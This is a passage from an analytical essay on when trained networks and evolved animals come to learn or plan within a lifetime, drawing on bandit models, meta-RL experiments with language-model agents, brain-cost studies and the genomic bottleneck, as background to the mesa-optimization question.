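Suppose the agent pulls the uncertain arm n times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. The best number of exploratory pulls, n*, is the n that maximizes

−n + (T − n) E[μ · p(μ̂ > 0)]

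Here μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after n pulls, based on the payoffs so far and the knowledge that μ is usually near −1. The n exploratory pulls lose 1 each on average. The other T − n pulls earn μ each if μ̂ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Without noise (σl = 0), one pull reveals μ. The agent then keeps the uncertain arm only if μ is positive, so each later pull earns E[max(μ, 0)], the average of μ with negative values counted as zero. For this distribution,

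E[max(μ, 0)] = σp φ(1/σp) − Φ(−1/σp)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. Learning is worthwhile when (T − 1) E[max(μ, 0)] is greater than 1. With σp = 1, each later pull earns about 0.083, so the agent needs 13 of them to recover the first loss, and the shortest worthwhile lifetime is 14 pulls. With σp = 0.5, the uncertain arm is better in only about 2% of episodes. Each later pull then earns 0.004 on average, and the lifetime has to be at least 237 pulls. With σp = 2, the gain is 0.396 per pull and four pulls are enough.

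Noise keeps the estimate closer to −1. After n pulls, the standard deviation of the estimates across episodes is σp²/√(σp² + σl²/n), and substituting this for σp in the formula gives the gain per later pull. Noisy cases calculated this way are in the last three rows of the table.

| Task diversity (σp) | Noise (σl) | Shortest T at which learning pays | Exploratory pulls at that T |
|---|---|---|---|
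| 0.5 | 0 | 237 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 368 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 109 | 8 |

The tasks in the last row are twice as diverse as those in the second, but a lifetime must be almost eight times as long for learning them to be worthwhile. In the noisy cases, an agent that could stop exploring early after bad results would do somewhat better than the formula implies, because the formula fixes n in advance.

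Every row satisfies Stephens's condition, because μ changes between lifetimes and stays constant within each one. Regularity within a lifetime therefore makes learning worthwhile only if the lifetime is long enough for the agent to use what it learns.

### Networks that learned not to learn

Lange and Sprekeler trained recurrent networks on many combinations of σp, σl and T. The networks received their previous actions, their previous rewards and a clock reading. To measure exploration, they tested the networks on bandits in which the uncertain arm's mean was always −1, so every pull of that arm was exploratory.

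The networks behaved much as the theory predicted. In some conditions they tried the uncertain arm and then settled on the better one. In others they always chose the safe arm, even in test episodes where the uncertain one was better. The boundary between the two behaviors was sharp and moved with T as predicted. The theoretical agent is given σp, σl and T, whereas the networks had to learn their implications from training.

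Near the boundary, the result depended on the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the random events in training. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks with a lifetime of 100 pulls, in a setting where learning was slightly better in theory. Some networks explored, while others never pulled the uncertain arm. In settings farther from the boundary, all 1,000 adopted similar strategies.

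They attribute the split to two separate peaks in the reward, which the formula can illustrate. With σp = 1, σl = 3 and T = 400, ten exploratory pulls earn about 0.9 on average, but two pulls lose about 1.5, because two noisy rewards seldom justify switching arms. A network that rarely explores would therefore do worse by exploring slightly more, even though it would do better by exploring a lot more, so the reachability problem arises here with only two actions.

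During training, Lange and Sprekeler also gave the networks a bonus for varied behavior. They reduced this bonus over time and found it to be important. A different schedule might have changed how many networks ended up in each group.

When predicting mesa-optimization, the split means one trained network can be a poor guide to what its training conditions produce. Near such a boundary, the chance of getting a learner may be far from both zero and one. Averaging over many networks can also mislead, because the average amount of exploration may not match any of them.

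### A maze with three rewards

The second task was a 6 × 6 grid with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five places. The largest was farther away and could be in any of 11. The rewards did not move during an episode, and after collecting one, the agent returned to its starting corner and could go out again.

Networks trained with short lifetimes repeatedly walked to the small reward. With longer lifetimes, they searched for the medium reward first, and with even longer lifetimes, they searched for the largest. Lange and Sprekeler illustrate these strategies with training lifetimes of 10, 20 and 50 steps. The range of possible mazes was the same for all three, so the difference came from the time available.

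The networks earned less reward per step the more the test lifetime differed from the training lifetime, whether it was longer or shorter. A network that had learned to take the safe reward in a 10-step lifetime did not start exploring when given 100 steps.

Some of the adaptive networks took a shorter route once they had found the largest reward, and switched to the small one when too little time remained to reach the large one. Lange and Sprekeler call these hallmarks of model-based behavior, which uses knowledge of what actions lead to. The switch is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because the networks had a clock and could have learned a rule for what to do near the end of a lifetime.

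### More diversity, less learning

In the noiseless bandit, increasing task diversity (σp) always shortens the lifetime needed for learning to be worthwhile. But where greater diversity also makes a task take longer to identify, it can lengthen that lifetime.

Suppose that in each episode, one box chosen at random gives a reward of 1 every time the agent opens it, and the other boxes are empty. The agent has ten turns, and on any turn it can take a safe reward of 0.1 instead of opening a box. With five boxes, opening them one by one until the agent finds the reward, then returning to that box, earns 8 on average, compared with 1 for always taking the safe reward. With 100 boxes, searching earns only 0.55 on average. The more diverse set of tasks therefore favors the fixed heuristic of always taking the safe reward, even though opening the right box on every turn would earn 10 in each task.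 With 1,000 turns, searching would be better in both cases.

Hubinger and colleagues' toy model leaves out the time that learning takes, because it assumes that a network can search for a good response as soon as it receives a task. That is reasonable if the input contains everything relevant, as a chess position does. A network that must act to get information may not have enough time. A short episode therefore weakens the pressure to learn by trial and error, but not necessarily the pressure to plan with information that is already available.

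### Episode length in language-model agents

Training language-model agents provides a more realistic test. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* compares two ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and blackjack. One rewards success in single episodes, while the other gives the model three episodes on each task and rewards the total number of successes. The table shows how often each model succeeded in its third episode on two games not used in training.

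| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 22% | 27% |
| Single episodes | 45% | 21% |
| Three episodes per task | 55% | 59% |

Both models trained on the same set of games, so the variety of games can't explain the difference. On Mastermind, where each guess provides clues about a hidden sequence, single-episode training made the model slightly worse than it was before training. The single-episode model still explored, however. After failing once in the maze, it visited an average of 4.1 new locations in its next attempt, compared with 4.7 for the three-episode model and 1.6 for the original. Much of the advantage of three-episode training may therefore come from using the information rather than gathering more of it.

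*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* reports the initial loss from exploration that the bandit model predicts. It compares its cross-episode training with the best of four single-episode methods, using the same number of attempts per training update. The figures are the percentage of tasks each agent solved within one, two or three attempts.

| Task | Training | One attempt | Two | Three |
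|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper | Single-episode | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Minesweeper | Cross-episode | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Online shopping | Single-episode | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Online shopping | Cross-episode | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |
| Sokoban | Single-episode | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | Cross-episode | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |

In Minesweeper and shopping, the cross-episode agent did worse than the single-episode agent at first and much better by the third attempt. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it did not do worse at first. The player can see the whole board, so there is nothing hidden to explore. The later gain in Sokoban seems to have come from notes the agent wrote about its failures. When it could see only the record of its earlier attempts, its success rate after three attempts fell to 34.8%, below the single-episode agent's. In the other two tasks, it stayed well ahead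 without the notes.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model on three-armed bandits whose odds stayed the same for an average of 30, 10, 3 or 1 episodes. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70, 0.51, 0.33 and 0.04. Its scores in a small maze fell similarly, from 0.67 to about zero. They interpret these declines as exploration disappearing, but the scores alone are not enough to show this. Thompson sampling, a standard method that always explores, also fell from 0.61 to −0.07 on the same bandits, because even good exploration gains little when the odds soon change.

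Their memory tests are clearer. Each maze still lasted an average of 30 episodes, but cutting the context window from 1,024 tokens to 256 reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

Training that ignored rewards from later episodes had little effect on the bandit tasks, though it lowered the maze score to 0.41. The bandit result is a problem for the view that training must credit exploration with its later benefits. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's estimates vary when it has little evidence, which makes it try different arms without any incentive to explore. They also trained it on recordings of random actions, so it saw the results of every option, including those it would not have chosen.

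### When longer episodes make training harder

In the bandit formula, a longer lifetime never makes learning less worthwhile. However, it can make learning harder to find through training. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to complete tasks on websites under different step limits. An agent trained with a five-step limit improved quickly at first but then got worse, and it often stopped too early in tests that allowed many more steps. This resembles the poor transfer between lifetimes in the grid world. An agent trained with a 20-step limit learned slowly, partly because training also rewarded the useless clicks in successful attempts.

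In a larger experiment, the original model completed 55.8% of tasks. Training with a fixed limit of 10 steps raised this to 59.1%, while a fixed limit of 30 lowered it to 45.2%. Starting with a limit of 10 steps and increasing it to 30 during training gave the best result, 64.8%. After the limit rose, the agent went back and ran new searches more often.

*h1* (2025) analyzes a related problem, in which a task requires a series of correct steps and training rewards only complete successes. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes five steps in about 33% of attempts but 30 steps in only about 0.1%, so on long tasks it almost never receives a reward to learn from. Starting with short tasks and lengthening them avoids this, and in the paper's simplified model it greatly reduces the number of attempts needed.

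The benefits of longer episodes also level off. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, found plateaus in two sets of agent tasks, beyond which more interaction used more resources but added little success. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, report a similar pattern for agents that learn by imitating a stronger model's work at a computer terminal. When they cut the demonstrations off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, the number of successful attempts that involved recovering from an error was 61, 72, 82 and 83, respectively. The agents trained on the longest demonstrations also took more steps to succeed than those whose demonstrations were cut off at 12,000 tokens. But imitation can teach an agent to recover from errors without making recovery worthwhile to discover, so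 these results are less relevant to the bandit model than those from reinforcement learning.

### Short and long lives in animals

Simulations of natural selection give broadly similar results. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) evolved populations of 1,000 individuals with small neural networks. Each individual could spend the first part of its life learning which foods were good, and the rest eating. Learning evolved less often with a lifespan of 50 steps than with 500. When it evolved in short lives, the learning period had fewer steps but took up a larger share of the lifespan.

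Results near the boundary varied between runs here too. In one setting, with short lives and a moderate change in the food every ten generations, learning evolved in roughly half of 40 runs. Learning could also disappear before it became useful, because it does little for a network with random connections. To prevent this, Kozielska and Weissing made every individual in the first 10,000 generations spend 20 steps learning.

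Noise affects how useful learning is to foragers, as it does in the bandit. *Quantifying the Adaptive Value of Learning in Foraging Behavior* (Eliassen, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2009) contrasts an arctic fox that occasionally finds a dead reindeer with the same fox hunting eggs on a bird cliff. The fox finds carcasses too rarely to learn much about where to look, but it finds eggs often enough to soon learn which parts of the cliff are best. In the paper's simulations, foragers that judged a patch by very irregular finds could do worse than foragers that stayed for a fixed time regardless of what they found.

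A longer life can favor slower learning. In *Need for speed*, Liedtke and Fromhage (2019) simulated animals whose valuable foods included some that took practice to handle, and assumed that faster learning reduced the number of offspring. Investment in learning speed peaked when life was just long enough to master a food, then fell as longer lives gave slow learners time to master it too. A longer life can therefore favor learning while reducing the advantage of learning quickly. If the same holds for networks, lengthening episodes well beyond the point where learning becomes worthwhile could weaken the pressure to learn efficiently, provided that fast learning has some drawback.

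Evidence from real animals is harder to interpret. *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees* tested bees in the laboratory and then followed them outdoors. Fast learners collected food no faster than slow learners, who foraged for more days and so made more trips in total. Lifespan may also be an effect of cognition. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* covers 244 species and finds that those with larger brains for their size live longer. Its analysis best supports the explanation that larger brains lengthen life, perhaps by helping parrots survive. Brain size is only an indirect measure of learning.

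How much lifespan matters may depend on the up-front penalty for learning. *The importance of life history and population regulation* simulated young animals that could either learn for themselves or copy others. Longer lives favored individual learning, but when its up-front penalty fell from 5% to 1%, lifespan had almost no effect on the choice.

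## Brain costs and computing costs

In the rule q − c > p, the single number c represents everything an animal loses by learning. Part of that loss is the energy the brain uses, most of which the animal has to supply whether or not it is learning. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, as Jamadar, Behler and colleagues (2025) report in *The metabolic costs of cognition*. Goal-directed thought raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or roughly 1% of the body's resting total.

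A growing brain uses a much larger share of the body's energy than an adult brain does. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* estimates from brain scans that the brain's glucose use peaks in childhood at the equivalent of 66% of the body's resting metabolism and 43% of its daily energy requirement. From infancy to puberty, children's bodies grow more slowly when their brains need more glucose.

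Most animals can't cut their brain's energy use when food is short. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) notes that interrupting the brain's energy supply generally does lasting harm. Common shrews are an exception, because their brains shrink between summer and winter. *Captivity alters behaviour but not seasonal brain size change* reports that this also happens in shrews kept in semi-natural enclosures.

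Two hypotheses make opposite predictions about brain size in variable habitats. Under the cognitive buffer hypothesis, variable habitats should favor larger brains because a flexible animal can switch to other foods or feeding places in lean times. Under the expensive brain hypothesis, recurring shortages should favor smaller brains because an animal can have only as much brain as it can reliably supply with energy. Van Schaik and colleagues see the two as complementary, since one concerns benefits and the other costs. If so, variability alone does not predict whether brains will be larger or smaller.

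### Birds, frogs and mice

Birds provide some of the best evidence for the cognitive buffer hypothesis. For *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) measured the brain volumes of 1,217 species by filling museum skulls with lead shot. They used satellite images to estimate how much plant growth in each species' range varied between seasons and between years. Among birds that stay in one region all year, species had larger brains for their body size where either kind of variation was greater.

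The environmental measures explained only about 4% of the variation in brain size, though most of that variation reflects body size. Among owls, the same measures explained 44%. Sayol and colleagues could not rule out that some lineages already had large brains when they moved into seasonal regions. In that case, the habitat would have affected which species could live there instead of causing larger brains to evolve.

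Frogs show the opposite pattern. *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs* (Luo, Zhong and colleagues, 2017) compared 30 Chinese species and found relatively smaller brains where temperature varied more. The result was barely statistically significant, and brain size was unrelated to variation in rainfall or the length of the dry season. A larger study of 116 species, *How hibernation in frogs drives brain and reproductive evolution in opposite directions* (Liao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), found that species with longer winter inactivity had smaller brains for their size, along with more body fat and larger testes.

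Luo and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. A gram of brain uses about as much energy in a frog as in a bird or mammal, but the frog's body uses less than a tenth as much, so the brain takes up a larger share of the frog's energy budget. A frog that is inactive in winter also has little use for clever foraging during the months when food is scarcest.

Energy can limit brain size even without a change in variability. Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions*, compared high- and low-elevation populations in three groups of rodents. Mammals need more energy in the cold of high mountains, and the thin air makes that energy harder to supply. Mountain populations had smaller braincases in two of the three groups. In one of these, deer mice, the difference persisted in animals bred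 at sea level, so it was at least partly inherited.

The two hypotheses can both hold in the same place. In *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, Fristoe and Botero (2019) examined 1,280 species of non-migratory birds. Their relative brain sizes were roughly normally distributed in most of the world, but in the coldest and most variable regions, very large and very small brains were unusually common and intermediate ones were almost absent.

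Many of the large-brained birds there survive the winter by storing food, foraging in groups or changing how they forage. The small-brained birds include grouse, which can live on buds, twigs and conifer needles. These foods are available all winter but require a large gut to digest. The small-brained species also tend to have large bodies and many offspring. Birds that breed in the same places but leave for the winter show no such split between large and small brains.

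A prediction based on the average effect of variability would therefore describe almost none of the resident birds in the most variable habitats. Lange and Sprekeler's bandit networks also split into two groups near the boundary where learning becomes worthwhile. Which group a network joined depended on the random seed, whereas the birds' two strategies are associated with different diets and bodies.

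### Breeding guppies for brain size

Comparisons between species can't easily show whether a larger brain makes an animal better at anything, because species differ in many other ways. To test this, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for large or small brains relative to body size, with three separate populations for each. After two generations, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones on a learning task, but they also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Kotrschal and colleagues defend these results against critics in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

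The researchers put a card with two symbols at one side of a tank and a card with four at the other, with food beside only one number. They later showed the cards without food and recorded which side each fish swam to first. Healy and Rowe proposed other explanations for the difference between small-brained and large-brained fish. The small-brained fish may not have fed during training, which would have left them no chance to learn. The large-brained fish might have been hungrier, had a prior preference for four symbols, or relied more on sight.

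Kotrschal and colleagues reply that all the fish ate every day, since the food in the experiment was their only food. Untrained fish from the same populations showed no clear difference in their preference for two or four symbols. The answer on hunger is weaker because it rests partly on a test of only 24 fish, in which large- and small-brained fish did not differ significantly in how often they ate an unfamiliar food. They answer the suggestion about sight by saying that a shift from smell to vision should have changed the relative sizes of brain regions, and it had not.

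A later experiment with the same lines is more informative about flexibility. By then, selection had produced a difference between the lines of about 15% in relative brain size and 12% in the number of neurons. Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020), in *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, gave 96 females a choice between a red disc and a yellow one, with accessible food under only one color. After 30 trials they reversed the colors, and repeated this ten times.

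Large-brained guppies learned faster within each reversal. They also made more errors on the first trial after a reversal, apparently because they better remembered which color had been right before. But both groups got worse from one reversal to the next. Unlike the monkeys described earlier, which learned to solve each new pair of objects after a single trial, the guppies did not acquire a general strategy. Selecting for brain size improved simple learning and memory but did not produce this more advanced ability, and neither experiment tested planning.

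### What brain size measures

Brain size is at best an indirect measure of flexibility. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that it also rises with the amount of sensory information an animal processes, as in fish that sense electric fields, and with the precision of its movements. A larger brain may therefore mean better eyesight or more dexterous hands. In the frogs Luo and colleagues studied, only the optic tectum, which processes vision, shrank disproportionately with variation in temperature, so saving energy may have weakened the frogs' sight.

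Researchers also disagree about which measure of brain size matters. The studies of birds and frogs used brain size relative to body size. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* cites a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted performance on tests of self-control, while relative size predicted it only weakly. If this holds for other abilities, a habitat could favor larger brains relative to body size without favoring much more flexible behavior.

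Brain size does have some bearing on cognition. Van Schaik and colleagues cite studies linking relative brain size to learning, innovation in foraging and survival in new places. Within humans, brain size explains a modest but consistent part of the variation in intelligence. But to conclude from an association between habitat and brain size that the habitat favored planning, we would also need evidence that larger brains made behavior more flexible and that this flexibility came from comparing possible actions.

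### Three kinds of cost

"Brain cost" combines the resources needed to build a brain, maintain one of a given size, and use it on a particular task. These three requirements have different counterparts in machine learning. In the table, a forward pass is one run of an input through all of a network's layers, and reasoning tokens are the tokens in a language model's reasoning trace.

| Cost to an animal | Nearest counterpart | Can gradient descent reduce it? | Likely effect on search |
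|---|---|---|---|
| Building a brain | Parameter count and weight decay | Not the count, but weight decay shrinks weights | Favors search if search is the more compact solution |
| Maintaining a brain of a given size | The fixed computation in a forward pass | No, if the architecture is fixed | Little, until search needs more computation than the pass allows |
| Using the brain on a task | Reasoning tokens | Yes, if the training score charges for them | Disfavors search |

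Developers choose the number of parameters before training, so gradient descent can't save anything by using fewer. Weight decay is different. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty to the loss:

L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight that doesn't help lower L shrinks toward zero, somewhat as selection can remove tissue that an animal no longer needs. But as Vendrov objected earlier, shrinking weights is not the same as favoring a short program. The energy it takes to grow a brain doesn't measure the length of its description either, because a short set of instructions can produce a lot of tissue.

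The energy needed to build a brain can also prevent a useful one from evolving. Van Schaik and colleagues describe a "bootstrapping problem" in which a young animal must supply its growing brain with energy long before that brain can help it find food. They argue that large brains became possible where parents supplied the missing energy. Birds that feed their young after hatching have larger adult brains for their size than birds whose young find their own food. Training a network to search poses a similar problem, because a partly built search algorithm can't yet be used to find answers. Training on demonstrations can help by rewarding each step of a search before the network can use the whole procedure.

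### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two penalties that training might place on a network's algorithm. A penalty on description length favors algorithms that take few bits to specify, while a penalty on running time favors those that finish quickly. They expect the description-length penalty to favor mesa-optimizers and the running-time penalty to disfavor them, because search often takes few bits to specify but runs slowly. If training penalizes running time, the base optimizer does better by finding useful heuristics during training and storing them in the network.

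The maze example from earlier can show both effects. Suppose a list of turns for one maze takes 10,000 bits to store and 10,000 steps to read out. A general solver takes 2,000 bits, but needs a million steps to find a route. Let a be the penalty per bit and b the penalty per step. With K mazes to solve, the stored lists take 10,000K bits, so the solver has the lower total penalty when

a(10,000K − 2,000) > b(1,000,000 − 10,000)

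With one maze, the solver is better only if a bit is penalized about 124 times as heavily as a step. With 100 mazes, it is better if the two penalties are about equal. Varied tasks therefore increase the advantage of search under a description-length penalty, but a large enough penalty on running time can cancel that advantage for any fixed number of mazes.

A "brain cost" could mean either penalty, or a mixture of the two, so it could favor or discourage search. Planning might benefit an animal if storing fewer responses lets it have a smaller brain, but habits might serve it better if it needs a larger brain to plan at all. Predicting the outcome requires knowing how much tissue each solution uses, which can't be determined from measurements of whole brains.

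Hubinger and colleagues add what they call a speculative conjecture that, for any problem, neither the shallowest nor the smallest Boolean circuit that solves it can be a mesa-optimizer. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which operates once. Its depth, the longest chain of gates between input and output, measures time, and its size is the total number of gates. A short program can require a large circuit, because the program can store one search step and repeat it a thousand times, while the circuit needs a separate copy of the step for each repetition.

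Each layer of a transformer normally has its own weights, so a network that repeats one search step in ten layers of a forward pass has to learn that step ten times. This weakens the argument that search is a compressed solution. The argument applies better to recurrent networks and to language models that reason in text, which reuse the same weights at every step.

### Unused computation saves nothing

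For inputs of the same length, an ordinary transformer does nearly the same amount of computation in a forward pass whether it recalls a stored answer or compares several options. Adding a penalty μC to the loss, where C is the amount of computation, would not affect training, because C does not depend on the weights and the penalty's gradient is therefore zero. Gradient descent would not replace a working search with a heuristic just because the heuristic required fewer operations.

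If habits are enough for an animal lineage, a mutation that slightly shrinks the brain frees energy for other uses, such as the larger guts and additional offspring seen in small-brained guppies. Most of the saving comes from having a smaller brain, since an individual saves very little energy by thinking less with the same brain. A network of fixed size may lack this pressure toward habit, which would fit Ku and colleagues' finding that in-context learning persisted when it was no longer needed.

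Even without this pressure, search takes up weights and activations that the network could use for something else, so a network with little spare capacity may still do better with heuristics. Weight decay also continues to shrink the weights that carry out the search. Developers pay for the computation even if gradient descent doesn't penalize it, and they can choose a smaller architecture for the next model, or one that skips some layers on easy inputs, which would bring back part of the pressure.

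The forward pass also limits computation, which must end when the network produces its output. Using more steps within that limit adds no penalty, but the network cannot exceed it. Hubinger and colleagues describe this requirement as an implicit penalty on running time. They expect the ability to save and recall intermediate results to favor mesa-optimization by relaxing the limit. Reasoning tokens let a model do this by writing down a partial result and reading it in the next forward pass, so it can continue a search for far more steps than it has layers.

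### Charging for reasoning

Unlike layers, reasoning tokens vary in number from one answer to the next, so training can charge for them. Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems with heuristics, and a search that adds 2,000 tokens raises this to 80%. If the score is the success rate minus a penalty λ for each extra token, search pays when

0.80 − 2,000λ > 0.60

or when λ is below 0.0001.

| Penalty per token | Charge for 2,000 tokens | Net gain from search |
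|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.00005 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.0002 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The threshold depends on how training applies the length penalty. If only correct answers lose points for length, search is worthwhile up to λ = 0.000125, because the model loses points for its extra tokens only 80% of the time.

A model can also stop its search early. Suppose the first 500 tokens raise success to 0.72, and the other 1,500 add the remaining 0.08. At λ = 0.0001, the full search yields no net gain, but stopping after 500 tokens yields a net gain of 0.07. A moderate penalty would then shorten the search without eliminating it.

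The penalty could also make search more selective. For example, half the problems might be easy and half hard, with search raising success from 0.98 to 0.99 on the easy ones and from 0.22 to 0.61 on the hard ones. The averages are the same as before. At λ = 0.00015, searching on every problem lowers the score by 0.10 compared with never searching, while searching only on the hard ones raises it by 0.045. If the network can distinguish hard problems from easy ones, a penalty above the average threshold would favor using heuristics on the easy problems and planning only on the hard ones.

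The timing of the penalty matters too. Early in training, a clumsy search might use 2,000 tokens to raise success by only two percentage points. At λ = 0.00005, search would then lower the score by 0.08, and training would discourage it. If the same penalty began after search had become effective, search would still raise the score by 0.10. Two models could therefore finish training under the same penalty, one with search and one without, because the penalty began at different times.

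Two of the experiments on episode length are also relevant here, although they used limits instead of a penalty per token. Shen and colleagues' web agents explored more once training relaxed a tight step limit. Dang and colleagues' agents recovered from fewer errors when their demonstrations were very short, but the longest demonstrations added almost nothing.

These results are consistent with the idea that tight limits reduce backtracking and exploration, while looser limits remove steps that contribute little. A per-token penalty could have a different effect from a limit, because it discourages every extra token, even in short answers, but still allows a long search when the expected gain is large enough.

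If a model's reasoning gets shorter but its accuracy stays the same, it may still be searching. It might have dropped repetition, learned to search more efficiently, or moved some of the search into the forward pass, where the token penalty doesn't apply. It might also have replaced search with heuristics that work on the test problems. Testing the model on problems where the usual first approach fails would help distinguish these cases. A model that still searches should be able to switch to another approach, whereas one that relies on heuristics should keep making the same mistake.

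## What a genome can specify and what training can write

Energy limits the size of an animal's brain, but the brain also has to grow from instructions in its genome. In animals with large brains, those instructions are far shorter than a list of the brain's connections would be. Zador (2019) calls this mismatch the "genomic bottleneck" in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*.

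The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each can take four forms and so holds at most two bits, which makes six billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, with at least 1,000 synapses (connections) per neuron. Specifying where one connection goes means picking out one neuron among 100 billion, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. For 100 trillion connections, the total is

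10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

A list of the brain's synapses would take up about 600,000 times the genome's capacity, even if every base pair described the brain. *Lost in translation* uses a much lower estimate of one bit per synapse, which still makes the list about 17,000 times too long for the genome.

A genome therefore has to contain rules for growing a brain. Zador's simplest example is a rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbors, which wires a grid of any size. *Constructive connectomics* proposes that the family relationships among dividing cells produce gradients of gene activity across the growing brain, and that axons, the long fibers neurons send out, can follow these gradients to distant targets.

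The genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, and a complete table of the worm's neural connections would take under 100,000. Yet the worm still learns by association, so a shortage of storage can't be the only reason animals learn.

### The information funnel

Natural selection changes DNA, which shapes the brain only through development. Hubinger and colleagues call this indirect route an "information funnel", and it favors brains whose structure has a short description. A procedure for learning or searching can replace a long list of responses, so the funnel might favor mesa-optimizers. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so it has no such funnel. Hubinger and colleagues think one might reappear if an outer process learned to design architectures, because a single policy would then have to produce networks for many different problems.

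Animals may have become learners partly because their genomes were too small to store what they needed. If so, equally varied tasks would put less pressure on a network than on an animal to learn as it goes.

Suppose an animal may meet any of 10,000 equally common foods, and the right way to handle each never changes but takes 1,000 bits to specify. A genome with two million bits to spare can store the right response to 2,000 of them, so p is 0.2 if the animal fails with the rest. A learning rule that takes one million bits and gives q = 0.9 and c = 0.05 easily satisfies q − c > p, so the animal benefits from having it. A network with 20 million bits to spare can store all 10,000 responses, so its p is 1 and learning within an episode has no advantage.

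This reason for learning is separate from unpredictability. The information about the 10,000 foods is the same in every generation, so a large enough genome could store it, but no genome of any size could store which berries will be poisonous this year.

The genome's limited capacity could favor planning as well as learning. A planner needs to know what its actions lead to, but an animal can learn much of this after birth. The genome then has to specify only the procedure for using that knowledge.

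### Innate behavior despite the bottleneck

Zador nevertheless argues that most animal behavior is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of newly hatched turtles heading out to sea.

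Innate ability has a large advantage early in life. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, model it with

s(t+1) = s(t)[1 − α(1 − r(t))]

Here s is the probability that an animal is still alive, r is how often it responds correctly, and α is how dangerous mistakes are. With α = 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has an 89% chance of surviving 20 steps. An animal that hasn't learned anything yet, and is right 10% of the time, has a 15% chance.

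Innate and learned abilities also work together. When young rats first explore outside the nest, certain neurons immediately begin to respond to particular places, forming a map of the surroundings. The tendency to form this map is innate, but its contents depend on where the rat goes.

Horses and deer mice have elaborate fixed behavior even though their genomes are far too small to list every connection in their brains, so a genomic bottleneck does not rule out such behavior. When genomic storage is limited, evolution can produce a compact learning rule, but it can also produce compact growth rules that build a fixed skill. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that species under tighter genomic limits should show more plasticity after birth. Testing this would require separating the effect of those limits from the effects of lifespan and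 parental care.

### Networks grown from smaller networks

Shuvaev and colleagues imposed a bottleneck on artificial networks by using a much smaller network to generate the weights of a larger one. The larger p-network (for phenotype) performed the task. The smaller g-network (for genome) took labels for two p-network neurons and output the strength of their connection. The researchers trained the p-network briefly, fitted the g-network to the resulting weights, used the g-network to generate a new p-network, and repeated the cycle. They then tested the generated p-networks before further training.

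| Task | Compression | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Color photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Random starting weights give about 10% on both tasks. On the video game BeamRider, initial performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

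Transfer to new tasks had mixed results. When a g-network trained on digits was used for pictures of clothing, the network it produced learned slightly more slowly than one with random weights. For transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, the compressed version worked as well as copying all the original weights, with 92 times fewer parameters. Transferring only the first two layers worked better through the g-network than by direct copying, while transferring only the last two was worse than starting from scratch. These results suggest that compression preserved general visual features in the early layers, while the late layers remained specific to the original task.

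The compressed networks mostly started better but didn't learn faster. On CIFAR-10, their learning curves matched the ordinary curve once Shuvaev and colleagues shifted them to account for the head start. A partial exception was a simulated running cheetah under 50% stronger gravity, where a network generated by the g-network did poorly at first but then improved much faster than an uncompressed network carried over directly. The uncompressed network had often learned to tumble or slide instead of run and had to unlearn this.

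These experiments show that fixed skills can be very compressible, which weakens the inference from a small genome to a brain that learns. They can't show whether a bottleneck causes learners to appear, because the researchers supplied gradient descent as the learning rule throughout. The cycle also wrote what each p-network had learned back into its "genome", which natural selection can't do.

### Bottlenecks on the learning rule

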